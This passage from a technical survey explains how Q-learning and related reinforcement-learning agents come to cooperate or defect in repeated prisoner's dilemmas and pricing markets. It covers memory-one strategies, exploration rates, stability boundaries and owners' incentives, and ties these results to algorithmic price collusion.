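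Xu and Zhao tested the flow model in runs of fixed length, which lasted 100,000 units of 1/ε, or ten billion rounds at ε = 10⁻⁵. With that ε and α = 0.005, learners were still cooperating at the end of these runs when g was about 1.8 or more. This cooperation was temporary, because when Xu and Zhao let play continue until it converged, the learners eventually defected even at g = 1.87.

Convergence time rose steeply with g. Undercutting in the pricing market corresponds to a g close to 1, because a seller that undercuts slightly almost doubles its profit. At g = 1.4 and a discount factor of δ = 0.99, raising the learning rate α always shortened convergence time. At g = 1.6, convergence time rose and fell with the learning rate, as it did in the pricing market. Raising δ to 0.99 at g = 1.6 lengthened convergence time modestly at α = 0.05, where the drift stayed positive, but sharply at α =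 0.15, where the drift turned negative.

Auctions provide another check on the mechanism. A very high bid is like a very low price, since it wins but may leave little profit. Bidding too high while exploring is costly in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, but costs nothing extra in a second-price auction, where the winner pays only the rival's bid. Xu and Zhao moved gradually from the second-price to the first-price rule and found that convergence slowed throughout. When both bidders tried only best responses, the wait rose from a single exploratory move to over 10,000. It rose far faster when they could try any bid, as expected if costly exploratory bids cause the delay.

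### Frequent exploration and more than two sellers

Convergence times measured at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ do not apply to learners that explore often. Asker and colleagues' sellers had α = 0.1 and δ = 0, so α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0. At α₂ = 0.01, the lowest value Xu and Zhao tried, their fastest pairs converged after about 320 exploratory moves per seller. Asker and colleagues' sellers each chose a random price about 4,400 times at the highest exploration setting, yet most still settled well above the Nash price. The two markets differ in costs and price range, but the larger difference is that Asker and colleagues' sellers explored too often for greedy play to settle between exploratory moves.

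In *Less than meets the eye*, Lambin (2024) attributes high prices to this kind of simultaneous experimentation. Sellers first estimate how profitable each price is while their rivals are also experimenting, and these estimates persist after exploration has faded. In Asker and colleagues' market, the most profitable price against a rival that picks its prices at random is about 6. If the rival always charges 6, a seller would earn more by charging slightly less, but it may no longer be exploring enough to discover this.

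Conjeaud also found that collusion was stronger at moderate exploration rates than at the lowest rates above zero. If the wait for competition were simply proportional to 1/ε, collusion should have been strongest at those lowest rates. In this simulation, two sellers chose among 15 prices for two million rounds, with exploration rates spaced evenly between 0 and 1. Customers did not all buy from the cheaper seller, so the exploration rate may not be the only reason the result differs from 1/ε scaling.

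Xu and Zhao's simulations also involve only two sellers. In Asker and colleagues' simulations without exploration, all pairs settled above the Nash price, compared with 71.5% of groups of three, 19.9% of groups of four and 0.1% of groups of ten. High prices formed much less often in larger groups, but the simulations didn't test how long those prices would survive exploration. Each additional seller can break a shared price by undercutting it, but can also inflate its own Q-values by trying unprofitable prices, so adding sellers could either lengthen or shorten convergence time.

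## Learners that remember the last round

A memory-one learner, which remembers the previous round, can cooperate while its partner cooperates and defect after its partner defects. If the players care enough about future payoffs, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Memory-one learners can therefore cooperate because it gives them a higher long-run payoff, whereas stateless learners can cooperate only by misjudging what defection would earn them. Exploration helps determine which of several equilibria memory-one learners play most of the time.

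We therefore know little about what two algorithms do if we know only that they have reached an equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) draws this conclusion from the folk theorem, a standard result that patient players of a repeated game can sustain almost any payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. We also need to know which equilibrium the algorithms reach.

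### Strategies with one round of memory

A memory-one learner has one greedy action for each of the four outcomes of the previous round, which gives 16 possible strategies. The table shows four of them. The first letter in each row is the learner's last move and the second is its opponent's.

| Last round | Always-defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | D | C | C | C |
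| **CD** | D | D | D | D |
| **DC** | D | D | D | C |
| **DD** | D | D | C | D |

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning R or T and switches after earning P or S. When two such players make the same move, both cooperate in the next round. When their moves differ, both defect.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2022) explain in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that when exploration is rare, only always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift can be equilibria between two ε-greedy learners that remember the last round. Always-defect is an equilibrium at every discount factor δ. A player who defects against grim trigger gains T − R once and then earns P instead of R in every later round, so grim trigger is an equilibrium if δ > (T − R)/(T − P). Win-stay lose-shift punishes for only one round, so it requires a higher discount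 factor, δ > (T − R)/(R − P). With T = 14, R = 10, P = 3 and S = 0, the two thresholds are about 0.36 and 0.57.

Tit-for-tat is missing from the list although it can sustain cooperation between patient players who never make mistakes. A tit-for-tat opponent's next move depends only on what the learner did last, so the learner faces the same prospects after CC as after CD. It will learn to take the same action in both cases, but tit-for-tat requires it to cooperate after CC and defect after CD. In the donation game, Geng and colleagues find that a learner facing tit-for-tat switches to always cooperating if it is patient and to always defecting otherwise.

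### One accidental defection

Suppose two learners have been cooperating and learner 1 defects once by exploration. Each cell shows learner 1's move first.

| Round | Both play grim trigger | Both play win-stay lose-shift | Both play tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (learner 1 explores) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | D, D | D, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| 4 | D, D | C, C | C, D |

Under grim trigger, one mistake ends cooperation until both learners cooperate by exploration in the same round. Cooperation breaks down with a probability of about ε per round and recovers with a probability of ε²/4. If the learners never change their strategies, they cooperate jointly in exactly ε/4 of all rounds, or 2.5% at ε = 0.1. Under win-stay lose-shift, the pair returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. At ε = 0.1, it cooperates jointly in about 82% of rounds and defects jointly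 in about 9%.

An always-defect pair also recovers when one learner cooperates by exploration, because both defect in the next round. This leaves two strategies that can keep a pair stable despite exploration: always-defect, which leads to defection, and win-stay lose-shift, which leads to cooperation.

### How memory corrects the estimate of defection

Cooperation between stateless learners becomes less stable each time one of them defects alone, because the defection raises that learner's Q(D) towards a value higher than Q(C). In the example with δ = 0.9, that value is 104 and Q(C) is 100. The update is calculated as if the learner could go straight back to earning 10 per round.

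A learner that remembers the last round has separate Q-values for the situation after it defects alone. Under win-stay lose-shift, that situation leads to one round of mutual defection and then to cooperation, so it is worth 3 + 0.9 × 100 = 93. Defecting after mutual cooperation is then worth 14 + 0.9 × 93 = 97.7, which is less than the 100 from continuing to cooperate. The learner's estimate for defecting approaches 97.7 however often it tries a lone defection, so cooperation remains the greedy action.

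The partner's Q-values are more vulnerable. The partner received 0 for cooperating, which moves its Q-value for cooperating after mutual cooperation from 100 towards 0.9 × 93 = 83.7. At α = 0.05, one such loss lowers this Q-value by about 0.8. Three in quick succession would bring it down to the 97.7 for defection, and the partner might then abandon the strategy. At α = 0.5, a single loss is enough. Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium at both learning rates, but learners with a high rate will not keep playing it for long.

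### How much exploration an equilibrium can withstand

Exploration also changes which strategies are equilibria, because a learner's best reply depends on how often its opponent departs from its greedy action. Barfuss and Meylahn derive the conditions for Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Expected SARSA values the next round by averaging over the moves the learner might make, including exploratory ones, whereas Q-learning assumes it will take the best action. With R = 1 and P = 0, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium if

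δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²].

For T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the threshold for the discount factor is 0.5 when ε is close to zero and about 0.6 at ε = 0.1. When ε is above about 0.33, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. A learner benefits from cooperating because its partner will then cooperate in the next round, and frequent random moves make that benefit less certain.

In the same game at ε = 0.1, grim trigger is an equilibrium only when the discount factor δ is between about 0.38 and 0.90. Above 0.90, a learner in mutual defection does better by cooperating every round until its partner cooperates by exploration. This takes about 20 rounds at a loss of 0.2 each, or 4 in total. Cooperation then lasts about 10 rounds and earns the learner about 1 more per round than defection would. A patient learner values this later gain enough to accept the loss, so it stops playing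 grim trigger.

### From always-defect to win-stay lose-shift

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a pair of learners can start at always-defect and reach the win-stay lose-shift equilibrium. The learners first pass through lose-shift, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects after every other outcome.

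The first theorem assumes that the learners never explore. Optimistic initial Q-values push them towards cooperation, where "optimistic" means that the initial Q-value of cooperating after mutual defection is higher than the value of defecting forever. In the example below, which uses the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, defecting starts with the higher Q-value after every outcome. After mutual defection, the initial Q-values are 60 for defecting and 50 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they are 90 for defecting and 80 for cooperating.

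| Strategy | What the pair does | Q-value that drives the change | When the strategy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-defect** | Defects every round | Defecting after DD falls from 60 towards 30 | When it drops below 50 |
| **Lose-shift** | Alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Defecting after CC falls from 90 towards 63 | When it drops below 80 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | Cooperates every round | Cooperating after CC rises from 80 towards 100 | Never |

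For the pair to settle into cooperation in this example, the initial value of cooperating must be between 30 and about 63 after mutual defection, and between about 63 and 100 after mutual cooperation. If the first value were below 30, the pair would never try cooperation. If the second were too low, the pair could keep alternating forever.

The second theorem adds exploration. For small enough ε and α, and with the same kind of optimistic initial values, the pair reaches a cooperative strategy with high probability within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds the number of exploratory moves likely in that time and shows that so few moves cannot change the Q-values much. The learners therefore reach cooperation because of their optimistic initial values and despite exploration.

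The theorem guarantees only that the pair reaches either win-stay lose-shift (Pavlov) or lose-shift, so describing it as convergence to Pavlov overstates the result. A lose-shift pair cooperates only every other round. The theorem also describes how the pair first reaches cooperation, but doesn't show how long cooperation lasts if the learners keep exploring.

Both proofs also depend on self-play, which here means that the two players share a single table of Q-values. They change strategy at the same moment, so without exploration neither ever cooperates while the other defects. Two learners with separate tables would usually make the first switch at different times, and the earlier one would cooperate against a defector and receive S, which could send it back to defection. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis.

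In their simulations, lower values of α and ε made cooperation more likely, as the theorem predicts. They ran 100 pairs for 2,000 rounds at each setting, in Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game with g = 1.8 and δ = 0.6. No pair cooperated when each player took its non-greedy action 20% of the time (ε = 0.4). Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, also led from always-defect to win-stay lose-shift, but by a different path. The network first trained for 500 iterations against a random opponent and learned to defect. It then played against itself while exploration fell, and began to cooperate after CD, then after DD and finally after CC. After about 6,000 iterations it went back to defecting after CD, which completed win-stay lose-shift.

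### Random fluctuations between separate learners

Barfuss and Meylahn find that, for learners with separate tables, randomness in the learning process roughly doubles the share of pairs that reach win-stay lose-shift. They first removed the randomness by updating each Q-value by its exact average change. At δ = 0.99, at most 40 to 50% of 250 random starting points then led to win-stay lose-shift, and only when α and ε were both below about 0.1.

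They then let the learners update from finite batches of a few thousand rounds. The average over a batch differs by chance from the true average, so the Q-values fluctuate. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the share of 1,000 pairs playing win-stay lose-shift rose steadily to more than 80%. The shares playing always-defect and grim trigger rose at first, then declined.

Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that the fluctuations push pairs out of all three equilibria, but least often out of win-stay lose-shift, so pairs gradually collect there. This resembles the argument for stochastic stability, but with one round of memory the state hardest to leave can be cooperative.

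The payoffs in this game are fixed, so the fluctuations come from exploration. The exploration rate has to be neither too high nor too low. Few pairs cooperated at ε = 0.3, while at ε = 0.03 cooperation took longer to emerge than at intermediate rates. Learners that updated after every round took on the order of a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, compared with 100,000 for learners that used batches.

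Geng and colleagues obtained a similar result from a less favourable start. Their learners started with defection as their greedy action after every outcome, in a donation game where cooperating cost 1 and gave the other player 5. With batches of 64 rounds, a discount factor of 0.999 and an exploration rate that fell from 1 to 0.01, pairs moved from always-defect to win-stay lose-shift. Always-defect was still an equilibrium, but random variation in the batches moved learners out of it.

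### Early attempts to locate the boundary

These simulations show that memory-one learners can cooperate, but they cover only a few games. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) searched for a general boundary between cooperation and defection by simulating 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates (α) and exploration rates (ε). Each combination was simulated for 100 games of a million rounds each, with α and ε fixed at values between 0.01 and 0.1.

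Schaefer used an evolutionary model that Foster and Young had developed, in which a population drifts towards cooperation or defection while random shocks disturb it. The model gives a measure of how strongly the payoffs pull players in each direction. Cooperative strategies began to appear when the ratio of the pull towards cooperation to the pull towards defection reached about

δ/(1 − δ) × K(α) × ε,

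where K(α) is a factor that Schaefer estimated from the simulations for each learning rate. At a given α, more exploration therefore calls for payoffs that favour cooperation more strongly. The boundary held for both high and low initial Q-values, although Schaefer had no theory that explained why it should apply to Q-learners. Schaefer also applied the measure to human players.

### Comparing the stability of two equilibria

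Meylahn and Schäfer derive a boundary from the Q-values. In their model, two memory-one learners with separate tables keep α and ε constant. Cooperation is measured by the share of time the learners spend in cooperative pairs of strategies.

They first prove that if α is small enough, the learners will, from any starting point, visit infinitely often every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. The proof works because exploration can produce any finite sequence of moves. With some small probability, an opponent will behave for a long stretch as if it were following a particular strategy, and the learner will learn the best reply to it. Over an unlimited run, such stretches must keep occurring.

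The theorem implies that neither cooperation nor defection can trap the learners forever, but it does not determine how they divide their time. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the shares of time approach the same long-run distribution whatever the initial Q-values. Their simulations support the conjecture, but they could not verify one condition that a standard proof would need.

The theorem also covers only very low learning rates. Its upper limit on the learning rate α is below 0.0004 at every discount factor in the paper's main simulations, which used rates of 0.1 to 0.2. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the result may well hold at higher rates, but the evidence for this comes from simulation.

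Meylahn and Schäfer compare the gaps between Q-values at always-defect and at win-stay lose-shift to predict which strategy learners spend more time playing. A learner leaves an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of its Q-values for cooperating and defecting after some outcome of the previous round. This should happen most easily where the gap between the two values is smallest.

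At always-defect, the opponent's next move does not depend on what the learner does now, so the gap is the immediate gain from defecting:

gap at always-defect = (1 − ε/2)(P − S) + (ε/2)(T − R).

At win-stay lose-shift, the smallest gap occurs after CC or DD, when both learners intend to cooperate. Cooperating costs the learner some payoff now but makes it more likely that the two moves match, by 1 − ε. After matching moves, both learners intend to cooperate in the next round, and after differing moves, both intend to defect. The gap is therefore

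gap at win-stay lose-shift = δ(1 − ε)[(1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S)] − (1 − ε/2)(T − R) − (ε/2)(P − S).

The first part is the benefit in the next round and the rest is the immediate cost. Setting the two gaps equal and solving for δ gives the boundary:

δᶜ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

Meylahn and Schäfer predict that learners will use cooperative strategies most of the time if δ is above δᶜ. With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the numerator is 0.6. At ε = 0.1, the denominator is 0.9 × 1.23 = 1.107, so δᶜ is about 0.54. At ε = 0.2, the denominator is 0.8 × 1.06 = 0.848, so δᶜ rises to about 0.71.

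| ε | Gap at always-defect | Gap at win-stay lose-shift, δ = 0.65 | δᶜ | Prediction for δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.100 | 0.255 | 0.43 | cooperation |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.165 | 0.54 | cooperation |
| 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.71 | defection |
| 0.3 | 0.115 | 0.017 | 0.96 | defection |

Exploration hardly changes the gap at always-defect but sharply reduces the gap at win-stay lose-shift. At δ = 0.65, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the prediction. Win-stay lose-shift is still an equilibrium at ε = 0.2, but its gap is now smaller than the gap at always-defect.

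The boundary δᶜ is much stricter than the condition for equilibrium. When ε is close to zero, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium if δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). The boundary is (T − R + P − S)/(R − P). The extra P − S is the loss from cooperating against a defector, which makes always-defect more stable. With payoffs of 14, 10, 3 and 0, the equilibrium threshold is 0.57 and the boundary is 1. The boundary predicts that defection will dominate in that game at every discount factor, even though win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium when δ is above 0.57.

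Comparing gaps is only a rough test of stability, because an equilibrium with a wide gap can still be fragile if its Q-values fluctuate widely. Geng and colleagues show how both matter in a simpler case, stateless learners in the stag hunt. There the rate of leaving an equilibrium depends on the squared ratio of the gap to the amount by which the opponent's move changes the unused action's payoff. Meylahn and Schäfer leave the size of the fluctuations out of their formula because the exploration rate is the same in every equilibrium, though they note that the payoffs affect the fluctuations too. Their formula also omits the learning rate α.

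### Testing the boundary

Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, running each combination ten times for 200 million rounds. The runs started from different Q-values, including very high ones, very low ones and those of each equilibrium. In preliminary tests, the starting point still mattered after 200 million rounds when the learning and exploration rates were low or the discount factor was high. The main simulations therefore used learning and exploration rates between 0.1 and 0.2 and discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85.

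They scored the predictions by macro F1. For each outcome, precision is the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases of that outcome that the rule predicts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for cooperation and defection. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

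When Meylahn and Schäfer classified runs by the learners' strategies, the boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95. Moving the boundary in either direction lowered the score. Grim trigger almost never appeared, as expected, because a single exploratory defection can end its cooperation.

The score depends on what counts as cooperation, however. The learners' moves give a stricter test than their strategies:

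| A run counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Mutual defection takes up less than half of all rounds | about 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation takes up at least half of all rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation is more than half as frequent as under constant win-stay lose-shift | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The boundary thus predicts well when mutual defection stops dominating, but is much less reliable about when mutual cooperation takes over. This is partly due to exploration, since at ε = 0.2 even two learners who never abandoned win-stay lose-shift would both cooperate in only about 67% of rounds. Near the boundary, the learners also spend a lot of time with one cooperating and the other defecting. They share the two roles equally, and taking turns usually gives them a higher payoff than mutual defection. In a pricing market, customers could therefore face a high price from one seller much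 of the time, even though the sellers seldom charge high prices together.

The rule also becomes less accurate at low rates of learning and exploration. Its macro F1 for strategies was 0.85 at α = ε = 0.05 and 0.82 at α = ε = 0.025. Meylahn and Schäfer attribute the decline to runs that were too short to reach the long-run distribution. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle what happens when exploration is very rare. The formula predicts that cooperation becomes easier as ε falls, while the proofs for stateless learners show that defection takes over entirely. Those proofs do not cover learners with memory, and the learners in the simulations that support the formula explore in at least one round in ten.

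### When actions change the environment

Learners can also respond to each other's past moves without observing them, if those moves change the environment. Geng and colleagues simulated ε-greedy learners in a donation game with a productive state and a degraded state. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1, but it raises the other player's by 5 in the productive state and only 2 in the degraded one. The next round is productive if both players cooperate and degraded if either defects.

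The learners see only the current state, which shows whether both cooperated in the previous round. Cooperating in the productive state and defecting in the degraded one works like grim trigger, and exploration undermines it in the same way. Cooperating in both states is more robust. A defector gains 1 immediately but receives 2 instead of 5 from its partner in the next round, so cooperating is the better choice if δ is above 1/3. Starting from defection, the simulated learners consistently came to cooperate in both states.

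Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, find that more exploration can help cooperation in such a setting. Their learners use an actor–critic method instead of the ε-greedy rule. This method stores the probability of each action separately from its estimated value. The learners also receive a bonus, with weight η, for keeping their choices random. When learning settles, they choose by the Boltzmann rule with η as the temperature. If one action is worth 3 more than the other, they choose it about 400 times as often at η = 0.5 and about seven times as often at η = 1.5.

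In their game, any defection sends the players to a degraded state where both earn nothing, and the environment has a 5% chance of recovering in each round. At a discount factor of 0.9 and η = 0.5, about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation and the rest to defection. At η = 1.5, all the starting policies led to cooperation. Raising η added randomness that weakened the learners' preference for defection, so they cooperated more often and kept the environment productive for longer, which raised the value of cooperating again. At η = 3 and above, the randomness began to weaken the preference for cooperation as well.

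## Learners that explore at different rates

Two firms that set up their pricing software separately have no particular reason to choose the same exploration rate, and one might profit by exploring more or less than the other. Unequal rates have little effect on the long-run outcome when exploration is very rare. At the higher rates many simulations use, a difference in rates affects how often the learners cooperate and which one earns more.

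If learner 1 explores ten times as often as learner 2, and both rates shrink towards zero in that proportion, each exploratory move still has a probability of order ε. Counting exploratory moves therefore still gives the long-run outcome, which remains defection. Xu and Zhao's theorem covers this case because it only requires the probability of every exploratory move to stay between two fixed multiples of ε. Dolgopolov's results for the prisoner's dilemma also apply to learners that explore by different rules.

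The ratio between the rates does affect how much cooperation remains before the limit. Waltman and Kaymak's calculation for α = 1 extends easily to learners with rates ε₁ and ε₂. Either learner can end cooperation by defecting alone, so the pair leaves cooperation with a probability of about (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 per round. It leaves defection only when both explore at once and cooperate, which has a probability of ε₁ε₂/4. The pair therefore cooperates in a share of rounds equal to about

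ε₁ε₂ / [2(ε₁ + ε₂)].

| Learner 1's rate | Learner 2's rate | Share of rounds with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.045% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.025% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 0 | none |

When the rates are far apart, this share is close to half the lower rate, however high the other rate is.

Counting exploratory moves no longer works if one learner's rate shrinks as a power of the other's. If learner 1 explores at rate ε and learner 2 at rate ε², one exploratory move by learner 2 is about as rare as two by learner 1. Xu and Zhao's assumption excludes this case, but their proof suggests that defection still wins in the prisoner's dilemma. In that proof only one player needs to explore to end cooperation, so learner 1 can do it alone. Ending mutual defection requires both to explore in the same round. The probability of that is now of order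 ε³ instead of ε², so defection is even harder to leave.

The outcome could change in other games. Suppose only learner 1 can end one lasting state, and only learner 2 can end another. If their exploration rates stayed in a fixed ratio, the pair would divide its time between the two states. If learner 2's rate were instead the square of learner 1's, the pair would spend almost all its time in the state that only learner 2 can end.

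### When one learner never explores

Conjeaud proves that if one learner never explores and the other explores at any fixed positive rate, both end up with defection as their greedy action.

The learner that never explores updates only the Q-value of its greedy action. While it cooperates, each defection by its partner lowers its Q(C). With the example payoffs, α = 0.05 and δ = 0, a learner with Q(C) = 10 and Q(D) = 3 switches to defection after its partner defects 24 times in a row. Because the partner explores, a long enough run of defections is certain to happen eventually. After the switch, the learner's Q(C) is below 3 and its Q(D) never falls below 3, so it never cooperates again. Its partner then learns to defect as well, because it faces an opponent that always defects.

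This proof shows that defection must eventually occur, but not how soon. If the partner still prefers cooperation and has an exploration rate of 0.1, the probability that its next 24 moves are all defections is less than 10⁻³¹. Defection can occur much sooner if about twenty lone defections raise the partner's own Q(D) above its Q(C), which makes defection its greedy action. In Conjeaud's two-million-round simulations of price competition, no collusion appeared when only one seller explored.

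Once both learners prefer defection, the one that never explores earns more. At ε = 0.1, the exploring learner cooperates by chance in 5% of rounds. It receives 0 in those rounds and the equilibrium payoff of 3 in the rest, an average of 2.85. Its opponent receives 14 in those rounds and 3 in the rest, an average of 3.55.

An established seller may have stopped exploring by the time a new competitor arrives. *Less than meets the eye* models a market in which the incumbent explores only while it is the sole seller, and only the entrant explores after entry. Prices then fall to the Nash level.

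Xu and Zhao point out that this matches their own simulations in which only one seller explored. An incumbent that has stopped exploring cannot inflate its Q-values again by trying unprofitable low prices, so it eventually settles on the lowest price, and the entrant follows.

Entry may still take a long time to bring prices down. When exploration is rare, the number of rounds this takes is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so prices take about ten times as long to fall if the entrant explores a tenth as often.

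When both sellers charge the lowest price, the entrant's exploration benefits the incumbent. In Xu and Zhao's market, that price is 0.1 and each seller earns 0.05. Whenever the entrant tries a higher price, it earns nothing and the incumbent earns 0.1.

### Owners who choose their exploration rates

A learner that never explores does well against one that does, so competition between owners might eliminate exploration and, with it, collusion. Conjeaud tests this in a two-stage game. First, two owners simultaneously choose exploration rates between 0 and 1. Their stateless ε-greedy learners then play a social dilemma forever at those rates, and each owner receives its learner's long-run average payoff.

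The theorem covers symmetric games in which players can rank the actions from least to most cooperative. When both players choose the same action, they earn more if that action is more cooperative, and each player does better when its opponent cooperates more. The least cooperative pair of actions is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who deviates from it alone does worse. The prisoner's dilemma is one such game, and so is price competition between sellers of differentiated products if their prices range from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

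Conjeaud calls a pair of exploration rates collusive if both owners earn more than the one-shot Nash payoff, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem states that every equilibrium in the choice of rates is collusive.

The proof also depends on what happens when neither learner explores. In the prisoner's dilemma, greedy play always settles on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so each learner ends up with either R or P. Conjeaud assumes that the starting Q-values are random and can lie anywhere in the range that learning could produce. Some of these values lead to permanent cooperation. For example, if δ = 0 and both learners start with Q(C) = 8 and Q(D) = 5, they cooperate, Q(C) rises towards 10, and neither ever tries defection. The average payoff over all starting values is therefore above P.

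The table shows what each owner earns in the example game if it can choose only between never exploring and exploring at ε = 0.1. Owner A's payoff comes first.

| | Owner B never explores | Owner B explores |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner A never explores** | both earn more than 3 on average | 3.55, 2.85 |
| **Owner A explores** | 2.85, 3.55 | depends on how often the learners cooperate |

If owner B never explores, owner A's only best reply is not to explore either, because exploring would earn it less than 3. Both owners then earn more than 3, so this pair of rates is a collusive equilibrium. If owner B explores at any positive rate, owner A can guarantee itself more than 3 by not exploring, so it would never accept 3 or less in equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to owner B.

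Random moves alone can raise payoffs above P, which may make the definition of collusion seem too weak. Two learners that always prefer defection and explore at ε = 0.1 earn about 3.40 each, because they sometimes cooperate by accident. But these rates would not be an equilibrium, since either owner could earn 3.55 by turning exploration off. More generally, if one learner always preferred defection, the other owner would do best to turn exploration off and let its learner settle on defection. So in any equilibrium where both owners explore, both learners must keep returning to cooperation as their greedy action. This result goes a step beyond Conjeaud's theorem but follows from the same argument.

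The equilibrium without exploration depends on the difference between an exploration rate of zero and one just above zero. Two learners that never explore can earn 10 per round forever. If both explore at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, their average over an unlimited run is close to 3, because they spend almost all of it defecting. Yet the two pairs would usually behave identically for the first billion rounds, so an owner who cares about the next few years has little reason to distinguish between them.

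The outcome also depends on the learners' starting Q-values. Conjeaud considers learners whose starting values equal what each action earns on average against an opponent that plays at random, as they might after a long period of joint exploration. With the example payoffs and δ = 0, these values are 5 for cooperation and 8.5 for defection. If neither learner still explores, both defect at first. At α = 0.5, two rounds of mutual defection lower Q(D) to 4.38, and the learners then cooperate forever. They switch because the average payoff from cooperation, (R + S)/2, is greater than P. In Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game, this condition holds only when the growth factor g is above 4/3. At lower values of g, the learners would keep defecting and earn only P.

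If owners can choose the starting values, a competitive equilibrium appears. An owner can turn exploration off and set all the Q-values so low that the first action its program takes always looks better than the alternatives. If both owners use this to make their programs defect forever, neither can gain by changing its settings. In every other equilibrium, both owners earn more than P. Conjeaud considers the competitive equilibrium pathological because the programs make no use of learning. However, a program that always defects corresponds to a firm that sets a competitive price and keeps it, which is not an unusual choice.

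### Why owners explore too much

Conjeaud's theorem shows that owners earn more than the Nash payoff in equilibrium, but not how much more or which rates they choose. To find out, Conjeaud used the simulations of two sellers with 15 possible prices, which included 50 runs for every pair of exploration rates, with 40 possible rates for each seller.

The sellers' choices of exploration rate had two equilibria. In one, neither seller explored. In the other, both explored at the same rate, which was higher than the rate that maximised their joint profit. The sellers' best replies generally led towards the second equilibrium, so an incumbent that had stopped exploring might have a reason to start again when an exploring competitor entered.

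Conjeaud then used the investment game to see why owners explore too much. The simulations used α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, covered many combinations of g and the two exploration rates, and usually ran for 100,000 rounds. Lasting cooperation through spontaneous coupling appeared only when g was at least 1.4 and neither rate was too high. As g approached 2, it appeared for up to 80% of the combinations of rates. The lack of coupling below g = 1.4 conflicts with the flow model, which predicts cooperation at g = 1.2 when the rates are equal and below 0.18. Conjeaud suggests that the method for detecting coupling may be partly responsible, but concludes that coupling is very unlikely at low values of g.

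Coupling was also less likely when the two rates were very different. If one learner often defects while exploring, the other's Q(C) doesn't rise enough while the two cooperate to keep cooperation attractive.

Within the range where coupling occurs, the learner that explores more can exploit the other. Suppose that in the example game learner 1 explores at ε = 0.2 and learner 2 at ε = 0.05, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0. While both prefer cooperation, learner 1 defects alone about 98 times per 1,000 rounds and learner 2 about 23 times. Starting from Q(D) = 3, learner 1 therefore needs about 200 rounds to make the twenty lone defections that raise its Q(D) above 10, compared with about 900 rounds for learner 2. Learner 1 switches to defection first and receives 14 in most of the following rounds. Learner 2 keeps cooperating for about a dozen rounds before its Q(C) falls below its Q(D). (These figures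 ignore smaller changes in the other Q-values.)

Conjeaud measured this effect at g = 1.7. When one learner explored more than the other, the pair more often entered phases in which the more exploratory learner preferred defection and the other still preferred cooperation. These phases also lasted longer. Phases with the roles reversed were short and rare. Raising either learner's exploration rate shortened the spells of mutual cooperation.

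An owner also gains directly when its learner explores by defecting during cooperation, but the other owner loses more. In the example game, suppose both learners prefer cooperation and explore at ε = 0.1. If owner A raises its rate to 0.2, its learner defects in 10% of rounds instead of 5%. Owner A earns about 0.2 more per round and owner B about 0.5 less, so their joint payoff falls by about 0.3. Owner A has no reason to consider owner B's loss, and owner B faces the same incentive, so both choose higher rates than would maximise their joint payoff.

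This incentive has a limit. When both learners prefer defection, exploring means cooperating against a defector, which lowers the explorer's payoff by about 3 each time at ε = 0.1. If an owner raises its learner's exploration rate so far that cooperation disappears, only this loss remains. Owners therefore stop short of the rates that would end collusion.

In the investment game, Conjeaud looked for equilibria at values of g from 1.5 to just under 2, using 1,000 slightly altered versions of the payoff data because the simulated payoffs were noisy. In every equilibrium found, both owners chose the same exploration rate. Except in the equilibrium without exploration, that rate was above the joint optimum.

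The equilibrium exploration rate first rose with g and then fell. When g is low, cooperation survives only a little exploration. It survives more as g rises, so owners choose higher rates. Close to g = 2, defecting against a cooperator raises the payoff by only 2 − g, while falling from mutual cooperation to mutual defection lowers it by 2(g − 1), so owners have less reason to risk losing cooperation.

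The jointly optimal rate fell as g rose but stayed above zero. Some exploration helps the pair because it makes coupling more likely and interrupts mutual defection with occasional cooperation.

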